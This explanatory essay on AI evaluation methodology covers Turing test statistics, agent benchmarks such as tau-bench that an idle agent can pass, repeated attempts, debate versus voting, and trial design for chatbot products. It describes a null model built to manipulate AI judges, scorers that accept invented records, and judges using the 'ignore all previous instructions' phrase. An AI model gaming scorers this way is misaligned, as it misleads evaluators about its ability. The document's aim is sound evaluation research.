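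If one fewer judge had been convinced, Eugene would have scored exactly 30% and failed. With only 30 judges, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 19% to 51%. The announcement doesn't report how often the judges recognised the human participants as human, so readers can't tell whether 33% was close to what a person would have scored.

*No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), a response published two days later, objects that Turing's 70% figure was never the test. It also reports a judge's estimate that judges had time for only four or five exchanges with each partner, because the system was slow and each five-minute slot covered two conversations at once.

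Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) mentions another criticism, that pretending to be a Ukrainian teenager masked the program's odd replies. When asked how many legs a camel has, Eugene answered "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" A judge might excuse this in a child writing in a foreign language. The fair comparison would be with a real 13-year-old from Ukraine, who would probably have known the answer.

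*No, the Turing Test has not been passed* cites an old parody in which an electric typewriter that only hums perfectly imitates a patient who never responds. Some software benchmarks have a similar flaw, because a program can pass them by doing nothing.

### A person and a program at the same time

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports a larger and better controlled test. Jones and Bergen first released their results in 2025, and the journal version adds a replication with longer conversations. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, and then had to choose which one was human. The researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Everyone played four rounds as a judge and four as the person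 being judged, which produced 1,023 games after exclusions.

Some of the language models received only a basic prompt, with some background information and an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study.

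The table shows how often judges chose the AI system over the person.

| AI system | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | Not tested |
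| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports Bergen's view that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. The 73% win rate therefore measures the model combined with a prompt that people wrote and selected.

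### What ELIZA adds

ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist, turns the user's statements into questions by swapping pronouns, and uses stock phrases when it can't. Jones and Bergen included it in their Turing test because a 50% win rate could mean either that the AI imitates people well or that the judges are guessing. The same judges chose the person over ELIZA 77% of the time, so they can't all have been guessing.

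ELIZA's win rate also serves as a floor. GPT-4o won 21% of its games, which is no better than ELIZA did with a few simple rules from the 1960s. GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt did not significantly outperform ELIZA in either group, although the combined results suggest it was somewhat better.

ELIZA's 23% also shows how weak the 30% rule is. A program with that win rate has a 14% chance of fooling at least 10 of 30 judges. If five such programs enter a contest like the one in London, the chance that at least one passes is about 53%, assuming their results are independent. Eugene and ELIZA faced different judges and rules, so this doesn't show that Eugene was no better than ELIZA.

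Even so, ELIZA is an undemanding check, because judges who spot it might still miss a moderately good imitation. But when GPT-4.5 and Llama had only the basic prompt, with no persona, undergraduates chose the person over them more than 70% of the time, so they could also detect much stronger programs than ELIZA in some circumstances.

Some judges may still have been guessing. If attentive judges always recognised ELIZA, so that it won only when a judge guessed, its 23% win rate would mean that about 47% of the verdicts were guesses. If the same share of verdicts in the other games were guesses, GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt would have won only 23% of its games with attentive judges, instead of 36%. Guessing moves every result towards 50%, which makes a failing program look closer to passing. The true share of guesses was probably lower, because many judges had a reason for choosing ELIZA,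 such as thinking it was too sarcastic or rude to be an AI.

### Why 50% means less in a one-to-one test

In the three-party test, the judge must pick either the AI or the person as the human, so a judge who distrusts everyone can't lower both scores. If the judge can't tell them apart, each should win half the time.

In a two-party test, the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. The result therefore depends partly on how trusting the judge is, as these invented figures show.

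| Judges | Real people judged human | Program judged human | Result with a 50% pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90% | 60% | The program passes, although judges can often tell the difference |
| Suspicious | 40% | 40% | The program fails, although judges can't tell the difference |

A Turing test result should be judged by the gap between how often judges take the program for a human and how often they take real people for humans. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) used the two-party design, and judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time. That rate supports the title only if the judges took real people for humans about as often.

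*Who are you?* (2026) describes a two-party game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games and in 60% of games against a bot. The bots therefore fooled players 40% of the time, enough to pass the 30% rule. But if half the partners were bots, players must have recognised real people about 76% of the time, so they could often tell people from bots.

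### Passing because a test is small

Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. This rule is easier to meet in a small study. On Prolific, GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt won 42% of its 76 games, which was not significantly below 50%. The same win rate over about 110 games would have been significantly below 50%.

The main results don't depend on this weakness. GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more than half its games in both groups. The evidence for Llama is weaker. It won 45% of its games among undergraduates, with a confidence interval of roughly 36% to 55%, so judges may have identified it correctly almost two-thirds of the time.

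The problem is worse in a Finnish study. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because models have seen less Finnish text and everyday speech differs a lot from the written language. In their three-party test, 17 of 36 judges correctly identified the person, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen scored this as follows:

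identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / all verdicts = (17 − 16) / 36 = 0.03

A ratio of 0 means the judges performed at chance, and 1 means every judge was right. The model passed because its ratio of 0.03 did not differ significantly from 0. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, and a ratio of 0.36 would mean judges were right 68% of the time if none were undecided. So the study can't rule out that judges are about as accurate against this model as they were against Eugene. If Eugene's judges had to choose between it and a person, its 10 wins out of 30 would also have passed this rule. A study needs nearly 200 verdicts to reliably distinguish 60% accuracy from chance.

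The Finnish study also had no weak program like ELIZA for comparison. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that the ratio alone can't separate skilful imitation from poor judging, and they examined the judges' reasons instead.

### Longer conversations

The five-minute conversations in the first two experiments by Jones and Bergen typically contained only eight messages, counting both sides. That is about four exchanges, roughly what the judge in London had complained about. In the replication, 205 new Prolific participants had to talk for the full 15 minutes, and the median conversation had 22 messages. GPT-5 and Llama, both with the persona, still passed.

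More time may have helped the judges a little. On Prolific, Llama's win rate fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Neither drop is statistically significant, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two time limits. GPT-5's win rate of 59% is lower than GPT-4.5's 76%, but both the model and the time limit changed, because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 before the longer test.

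*The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which asked people to tell real group discussions from ones written by AI, also found no significant effect of length. Participants were right 61% of the time. The AI passed by the 30% rule, even though participants did better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The Finnish games lasted 30 to 100 minutes but weren't a much harder test than a short game with four exchanges. Each participant was judging and answering at the same time, and judges asked only about five questions on average. The model also received instructions to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue.

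### Judges' skill and expectations

Undergraduates were harder to fool than Prolific workers, whichever AI system they faced. Jones and Bergen suggest this may be because students could ask one another about campus life and current slang. A win rate therefore depends partly on what the judges and the human participants have in common. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or training discipline.

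People who claimed to know more about language models were not consistently better judges. We can't infer from this how real experts would do, and Jones and Bergen leave tests with experts in AI or psychology to future work. They also suggest paying judges for correct answers and letting them practise with feedback, which their participants didn't receive.

Some judges may have used poor methods. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something strange or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried either. The few who did may have been more skilful in general, so the experiment doesn't show that teaching these techniques would help.

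Expectations can also mislead judges. In the Finnish study, judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 of their verdicts after individual questions. Of those verdicts, 2 were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. In most of these cases, the model had written the colloquial answer. Judges who learned this could do much better by treating colloquial language as a sign of the model, at least until someone changed the prompt.

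### Can a machine be too convincing?

If judges couldn't tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they should have picked it as the human in about half of its games, but they picked it in 73%. Someone who knew this result could correctly identify the person 73% of the time by choosing the opposite of what the judges chose. The judges evidently noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem in a short chat. Some people would beat most others, so a machine that wins often needn't be unlike every human. This is reasonable, but every game in their experiment paired a person with a machine, so the results can't show how common such people are. Games between two people, with judges who believed that one was a machine, would show whether anyone wins 73% of the time.

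A machine that must seem more human than half of the people it competes against could still win through superficial tricks alone, although Jones and Bergen also argue that it couldn't. If judges choose whoever uses more slang, the machine can win by using more slang than its opponent. Linguistic style was the most common kind of reason judges gave, and the Finnish verdicts show how easily it can mislead them.

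The human participants were not a fully matched baseline either, because unlike GPT-4.5, they were not given a persona that had worked well in earlier tests. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as the model if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Giving half of the human participants the same persona would test this and show how much of GPT-4.5's advantage came from better instructions.

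## Agent benchmarks passed by doing nothing or by trying again

Many tests of AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks) have no human participants. One program sets the task and another checks the result, so nobody's hopes or wish to please can affect the score. These tests still need a comparison, because a program that does nothing can pass some tasks, and an agent that fails once may pass on the next attempt without having improved.

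### The idle agent in tau-bench

tau-bench, a benchmark from 2024, simulates customer service for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer. The agent has to answer requests, look up and change records in a database, and follow the company's written policy. At the end, a scoring program compares the database with the state it should be in. For some tasks, it also checks whether the agent's messages contain certain text.

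Some customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent checks the booking and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged, but so does an agent that ignores the customer. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that stopped immediately. It passed 38% of the 50 airline tasks and 6% of the 115 retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

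tau-bench also reports how often an agent passes the same task on every one of several attempts. In the original results, GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt but only about 25% on all of eight attempts. The idle agent does the same thing every time, so its score never falls. A stricter demand for consistency therefore makes doing nothing look better in comparison with real agents.

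Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, tested the official scoring program on recorded runs. A successful run got full marks, then zero after the researchers corrupted one of its database changes. The program therefore catches wrong changes, but it can't distinguish a deliberate refusal from silence. An empty run passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks (4.3%).

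The 6% that Zhu and colleagues reported is about seven tasks. Neither paper explains the difference, and the later one doesn't cite the earlier. The two teams may have used different versions of the task files, or an agent that stops immediately may be scored slightly differently from an empty recording. Two retail tasks hardly matter compared with 19 of the 50 airline tasks.

The problem also affects WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use websites. Some of its tasks have no valid answer, and the AI model that judges the replies accepts an empty one, so an agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of the tasks. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that only GAIA's developers had published a result for anything like a trivial agent, in this case a search engine.

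### Why subtracting the idle score doesn't work

An obvious correction is to subtract 38 percentage points from every airline score, but an active agent can fail the tasks that an idle one passes. Its score has two parts:

score = 0.38 × (pass rate on tasks the idle agent passes) + 0.62 × (pass rate on the other tasks)

Subtracting 38 points is correct only for an agent that passes every task the idle agent passes. The table shows four agents that would all score 50%.

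| Pass rate on tasks the idle agent passes | Pass rate on the other tasks | Score | Score minus 38 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19% | 50% | 12 |
| 80% | 32% | 50% | 12 |
| 60% | 44% | 50% | 12 |
| 40% | 56% | 50% | 12 |

The last agent passes almost three times as many of the other tasks as the first, but also makes many changes it shouldn't.

Real agents do fail tasks that the idle agent passes. On Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, GPT-4.1 passed eight of 50 tasks (16%) and DeepSeek R1 passed five (10%). If the leaderboard used the same tasks and answer keys, GPT-4.1 failed at least 11 of the 19 tasks that the idle agent passes, and R1 failed at least 14. Subtracting the idle agent's 38% would give them −22 and −28 points, which can't be a measure of ability. An agent usually fails such a task by changing a record it shouldn't have, and a real airline might well prefer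 an agent that doesn't reply over one that issues an unauthorised refund.

### Three ways to deal with the idle score

If benchmark developers removed the 19 airline tasks that an idle agent passes, the test would favour agents that grant every request, because those tasks test whether an agent can refuse a customer. Each of the 31 remaining tasks requires the agent to change the database or give the customer specific information.

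A second option is to require the agent to give an explanation, such as that this customer's ticket is non-refundable. An agent that says nothing would then fail, and the test would still measure restraint. But explanations are hard to check. If the scoring program only searches for certain words, an agent can pass by writing everything it knows. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that outputs the whole database passes 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks, slightly more than the idle agent. An AI judge could assess the explanation instead, but AI judges have weaknesses too.

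The easiest option is to report the idle agent's score beside every result. This requires no change to the tasks and also helps readers interpret results that are already published. However, readers will be tempted to subtract the idle agent's score from the other agents' scores. Reporting each agent's pass rate separately for the tasks the idle agent passes and the tasks it fails avoids this, because the idle agent's own rates are then 100% and 0%. Separate pass rates seem the best choice for an existing benchmark, while developers of a new one could require explanations as well.

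### What later versions fixed

According to Barres, one of the benchmark's developers, its successor τ²-bench came out in June 2025, and τ³-bench followed in March 2026 with corrections. These cover the airline, retail and telecom tasks, and Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, credits other users with many of them.

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) reports that τ³-bench changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench. Cao had independently identified seven tasks where the airline's policy permits more than one reasonable action but the answer key accepts only one, and all seven are among the 29. The developers changed the customers' instructions or the expected actions but left the unclear policy as it was. Two of the tasks depend on whether a customer may upgrade a basic economy ticket in order to change the flight. The new version allows this in one task and forbids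 it in the other.

Correct answer keys don't necessarily lower the idle score. If the right outcome is an unchanged database and the scoring program requires no message, an agent that does nothing will still pass. Anyone who uses the new version should therefore run an idle agent on it again.

The same applies to a shorter version of the original airline test. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* describes a "clean" set of 26 tasks, which leaves out 24 with wrong answer keys, unclear instructions or impossible requests. The set's developers removed tasks for these faults, regardless of whether an idle agent could pass them. The idle score on the clean set could therefore be anywhere from 0%, if all 19 idle passes were among the removed tasks, to 73%, if none were.

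Real agents do better on the clean set. The first nine agents in Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* score between 32% and 59%, while the first nine in its *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* score between 45% and 83%. But we don't have the score of a do-nothing agent on the clean set, so we can't tell whether an agent that scores 45% does better than one that does nothing.

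### A script that nearly tied with the best models

A simple script is another useful baseline. Zhang and colleagues also audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service, removes duplicates and submits the rest. On its leaderboard, the Kimi and Claude models both scored 97.5 out of 100. A script with no language model scored 96.8.

The benchmark's scaffolding performed nearly all of the task itself. It retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the records, whichever model was attached. The scoring program checked the form of a submission instead of its content. An empty set of records with a tidy report scored 0.648 out of 1, and a set of invented records scored 0.987, the same score as the correct set.

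The researchers then made the models do the work themselves and compared their records with the true ones. Average scores for eight models now ranged from 0 to 0.974. In a separate test of seven models, correcting only the scoring made no difference, because the scaffolding still submitted the same records for every model.

The script is the closest thing here to a control arm because it does the same task without the model. An idle agent wouldn't have shown how little the models contributed.

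Safety tests can reward inactivity even more. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, gives a good safety score to agents that complete few of them. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) points out that the benchmark counts a failed attempt as safe, just like a refusal. An agent that does nothing would therefore look perfectly safe, as would one that tries to cause harm but always fails.

The same audit compares models with a program that gives a constant answer on R-Judge, where the task is to recognise unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. R-Judge's F1 score combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that raise an alarm):

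F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If half the records were unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score fairly well without distinguishing safe records from unsafe ones. Its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

### Constant answers and AI judges

For tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing a letter, developers often ask a language model to compare two answers or grade one. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested three such benchmarks with a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant answer to every question. It won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, after an adjustment for answer length, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 on MT-Bench. These were among the top results on the leaderboards.

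The judge is vulnerable because it has to read the text it is grading, and that text can influence the verdict without answering the question. The researchers designed their answer to cheat, so 86.5% is not a floor rate like the idle agent's 38%. To measure the floor rate, they would have to submit a constant answer not designed to influence the judge, much as ELIZA provided a floor for the Turing test.

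The result is two years old and doesn't show how current judges would respond. Newer audits have found simpler faults. WebArena's judge accepted empty replies in 2025. Zhang and colleagues examined the scoring of nine benchmarks in 2026 and found one, ToolBench, that relies mainly on an AI judge and gives it no correct answer to compare with. They concluded from its code that a made-up answer could pass if stated confidently, but they didn't run the judge to test this. These findings don't show whether a constant answer could still reach the top of a leaderboard.

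### Passing on the second attempt

Repeated attempts are the model's counterpart of spontaneous improvement in people. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can fail a task and then pass it with no help in between. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The same agent can look excellent or useless depending on whether the benchmark counts any success or requires success every time.

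| Chance per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | Almost 0% |
| 10% | 65% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 35% |

The 65% figure applies when the agent has the same 10% chance of passing every task on each attempt. If it always passes 10% of the tasks and never passes the rest, it will still pass only 10% after ten attempts. Most benchmarks will fall between these two cases, so the ten-attempt pass rate can't be calculated from the average pass rate on one attempt.

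Attempts within a run may not be independent either. In one ComtradeBench task, GPT-4o always began by requesting page 0 of a document that started at page 1. In 14 of 30 runs, it eventually requested page 1 and completed the task. In the other 16, it repeated the failing request four to nine times and then stopped without completing the task.

Counting a task as passed if any attempt succeeds is reasonable when something, such as a reliable set of software tests, can identify the successful attempt. A customer who receives ten different answers about a refund has no way to tell which one is correct, so a single correct answer among them is little help.

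Retrying can also make useless advice look effective. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks. It fails about 50, and the researchers tell it to think again about those. Even if this instruction has no effect, the model will pass about 25 of them. If the researchers had also rerun the tasks it passed, it would have failed about 25 of those. The apparent improvement is regression to the mean, which occurs because the researchers retried only the tasks the model had failed.

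Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on the same 15 retail tasks from tau-bench, without changing anything. It passed 11 tasks the first time and 13 the second, so its failures fell from four to two. If the researchers had added a "check your work" instruction before the second run, they could easily have credited it with the improvement.

### Self-correction and debate at equal cost

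Researchers have proposed improving a model's answers by having it do more work. In self-correction, a model reviews and revises its own answer. In multi-agent debate, several models or copies of one model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Both methods produce more answers than a single attempt, so a fair baseline is a model that uses the same amount of compute on fresh attempts.

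Voting, also called self-consistency, is the simplest such baseline. The model answers the question several times from scratch, and the most common answer is used. On a question with two options where each independent attempt is right 60% of the time, the majority of nine attempts is right 73% of the time. A debate between three agents over three rounds also produces nine answers. If the debate were right 70% of the time, it would be 10 points better than a single attempt but 3 points worse than voting. Voting can also lower accuracy. If each attempt on such a question is right 40% of the time, the majority of nine is right only 27% of the time.

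*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) made this comparison on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using copies of ChatGPT. Debate did much better than a single answer, but only slightly better than a vote among the same number of agents answering once each. When the vote used as many answers as the debate, voting did significantly better, even though debate used more computing power because its agents also read one another's answers.

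*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* concludes that debate works mainly by finding an answer that several attempts agree on. Later work has mostly supported this. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate beat voting only slightly on average, and many of its wins and losses cancelled out.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested small language models in debates of three agents and three rounds, and compared them with nine votes.

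| Test | Debate compared with one agent | Debate compared with nine votes |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | +3.3 points | No clear difference |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | +6.6 points | No clear difference |
| Common sense (CSQA) | +5.7 points | −2.3 points |

The debates corrected mistakes, but voting without any discussion achieved at least as much for the same budget. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities from the first round, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models, and agents changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse. Someone who read only the transcripts could reasonably conclude that debate was valuable, because the transcripts don't show how well voting did. Nearly all of the gain from debate came from the first exchange. Among ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% in the second round and then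 stayed level through the fifth.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) used a different control, in which agents revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. On a difficult set of MMLU questions, revising alone did as well as debate or better for all three models tested, so the improvement did not come from the other agents' arguments. This doesn't show that revising an answer is better than starting again, because that would require a comparison with fresh attempts.

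The largest comparison is in *Think More or Read More?* (2026), which matched voting and debate by tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Voting did at least as well as debate in 93% of 980 combinations of settings and budgets, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. If the methods were equally good and the researchers used the usual 5% significance level, debate would be significantly better in about 2.5% of combinations by chance.

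Debate's disadvantage was largest when the budget was small, because agents spent much of it reading. The disadvantage almost disappeared when the budget was large. Self-correction did worse than debate as the number of rounds grew, because the model kept using part of its budget to reread its last draft and gained nothing from voting.

Most of these experiments used questions with a definite answer, where counting votes is easy. *RedDebate* (2025) studied whether models give safe replies to risky requests, and here three rounds of debate produced fewer unsafe replies than self-critique did, even when self-critique continued until it had written as many tokens. This is good evidence that extra writing alone doesn't explain the benefit. But the token count included only what the models wrote, not what they read, and self-critique is a weak baseline if it behaves as it did in the other experiments.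 A stronger baseline would generate several separate replies with the same total compute and have the model pick the safest.

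## Choosing the control arm, the baseline and the pass mark

The debate experiments show that the right comparison depends on the claim, so researchers should write down the claim before choosing a control arm. The control arm should match the AI arm in everything except the factor claimed to cause the effect.

| Claim | What the comparison group gets | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
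| The product is better than nothing | No treatment | Whether the AI, the attention or the hope helped |
| It is better than what people use now | Their usual tools | Why it is better, and for how long |
| Its special design matters | A general chatbot, with the same time and instructions | Whether either chatbot is better than nothing |
| The model helps, not the belief in it | A convincing sham AI, or another real model with its identity hidden | How much users gain in total |
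| The AI does the task as well as a person | Nothing, but people attempt the same task as a matched baseline | Whether the AI would help a person do it |

Testing two claims about a product may require two comparison groups. *Study protocol for a randomized controlled trial of RealConsent2.0* describes an online programme that encourages young men to step in as bystanders when alcohol is involved. To test whether the programme works, the researchers give their control group a different online programme that demands similar attention. They also want to know whether the new programme works better than the original version, which requires a comparison with that version.

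They chose their control with a framework from an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health. According to *Clinician's Guide to Evaluating and Developing eHealth Interventions for Mental Health*, the institutes set up the panel because researchers disagreed so much about control groups, particularly for digital treatments. *Control intervention design for preclinical and clinical trials* offers another tool, originally for stroke rehabilitation, for working out what the control contains and how it differs from the treatment. In the ChatMind trial, the differences would have included the promotional code that only ChatMind's users had to enter.

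A company may instead claim that its chatbot is no worse than an established treatment. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), a guidance document for drug trials, warns that such a result isn't evidence of a benefit unless the trial could have distinguished an effective treatment from an ineffective one. As with the FDA committee's hypothetical chatbot, an untreated arm would show whether the trial could do so.

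### Medical decisions with people's usual tools

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with the tools people already use. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios in which they had symptoms at home. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

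The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control arm, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most control participants used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each arm supplied 600 responses, with at most two from any one person.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
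| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

Across all four arms, participants chose the right level of care 43% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Without a control arm, the researchers could have credited the chatbots with the difference. But participants in the control arm, who used their usual tools, chose the level of care about as well as chatbot users and were better at naming a relevant condition. Their odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of chatbot users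 named one, about 47% of the control arm did.

Two problems in the transcripts may explain the gap between the models' own scores and their users' scores. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important symptoms. The models also offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and the conditions participants chose were hardly more likely to be correct.

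The result applies to the models of autumn 2024 and to people imagining an illness. Unlike people in the other arms, those in the control arm could also choose the source they knew best. That suits a test of whether a chatbot beats what people use now, but it means the trial can't show that chatbots give worse information than websites. The lack of a significant difference in the level of care also doesn't prove that there was none, because with 600 responses per arm the margin of error is almost 6 percentage points, and slightly more if two answers from the same person tend to be alike.

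Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real chatbot users, and their scores on the scenarios did not predict which ones real people would find hard. Simulated users may help researchers find faults in a trial's design, but they are a poor substitute for people in either arm.

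### Sixty passes out of a hundred

Suppose a company announces that its chatbot will pass if more than half of its users improve by a certain amount. Sixty of 100 users do. The 95% confidence interval runs from just above 50% to about 70%, so the chatbot passes.

Now suppose that 52 of 100 people in an untreated arm improve by the same amount. The difference is 8 percentage points, and its uncertainty comes from both arms:

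standard error = √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 100) = 0.07

95% interval = 8 ± 1.96 × 7 = about −6 to 22 points

The chatbot could be harming a few users or helping one in five. Its pass rate is still 60%, but the untreated arm, at 52%, would also have passed the company's test, which requires more than half.

A larger trial would narrow the interval. The usual target is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the assumed difference is real. For pass rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each arm is roughly:

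n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With 60% and 52%, this gives about 600 people per arm. Halving the difference to 4 points raises the number to about 2,400, because the calculation divides by the square of the difference.

Few trials of AI are this large. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running trials of how language models affect human performance. The median trial had 110 participants. With two equal arms and half the controls passing, a trial of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more.

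### Setting the mark on the difference

The company's 50% mark applied only to its users, but a mark for benefit should apply to the difference between the arms. If the company decides that 5 extra successes per 100 users would justify the cost, it can require the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference to be above 5 points. This test is demanding, because even if the true difference is 8 points, the trial would need about 4,300 people per arm for an 80% chance of passing.

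The requirement is reversed for harm. To show that a product is acceptably safe, the upper end of the interval must be below the largest increase in harm the company would tolerate. Suppose 6 of 100 users get worse, compared with 5 of 100 controls. The difference is far from significant, but the interval runs from about −5 to 7 points, so the chatbot could be making 7 in every 100 users worse. If the company's limit is 3 points, it hasn't shown that its chatbot is acceptably safe. If 5% of people get worse with or without the chatbot, showing that the increase is below 3 points requires about 830 people per arm.

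Even a study in which none of 100 users comes to harm can't rule out a harm rate of 3.6%. "No significant increase in harm" is therefore the easiest result for a company to get from a small trial, and setting a limit on the upper end of the confidence interval removes that advantage. The upper end also matters most in the biology trials, because the danger there is that participants succeed.

### What a pass/fail outcome throws away

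Both examples reduce each person's result to a pass or a fail. This treats someone who misses the mark by one point like someone who gets much worse, and someone who barely passes like someone who recovers completely. It also wastes participants. In the worked example about regression to the mean, untreated people who started at 16 had an average final score of 13.6, with a standard deviation of 4. If a chatbot lowered everyone's final score by one more point, detecting its effect would take these numbers:

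| Outcome | People needed per arm |
|---|---|
| Average final score | 250 |
| Share who improve at all | 480 |
| Share who improve by 5 points or more | 440 |
| Share who halve their score | 740 |

A trial that counts how many people halve their score needs almost three times as many participants as one that uses the scores themselves. This difference is smallest when the pass mark is set so that about half the participants pass, and it grows when nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails.

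Some outcomes are inherently pass/fail, such as whether a laboratory sample contains the intended virus or whether a customer gets the correct refund. Pass rates are also easier for the public to understand than differences in average scores. When an outcome can be measured on a scale, researchers can use the scale for the main analysis and also report the pass rate in both arms.

### Why the mark has to come first

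Someone who has already seen the scores can choose the pass mark that best separates the arms, or switch to another outcome. A useless product tested on ten unrelated outcomes has a 40% chance of showing at least one significant difference at the usual 5% level. Results at different pass marks on one scale are correlated, so trying ten marks is less misleading than trying ten unrelated outcomes, but it still favours the product.

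*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers name a single main outcome in advance and state how large an effect would matter in practice. It also recommends scoring both arms by the same criteria and, if the criteria have to change midway, reporting the results under both the old and the new ones.

A pass mark for the difference between the two arms also needs a justification. A five-point difference may be enough for a free app but too small for an expensive one. Fixing the mark in advance stops a company from adjusting it to the data, but the company can still choose a mark that almost any product would pass.

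### The proposed significance level of 0.005

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims that AI has a particular effect. It argues for the stricter level because early studies set precedents and researchers in a young field have many opportunities to get a significant result by chance. It allows a less strict level for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

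A stricter significance threshold can reduce the share of apparent successes that are false. Suppose researchers test 100 products, of which 10 work, and each trial has 80% power. They will detect about 8 of the 10. At the 0.05 level, about 2 of the 90 useless products will also appear to work, so roughly a fifth of the apparent successes will be false. At the 0.005 level, with larger trials to keep the same power, about 3% will be false.

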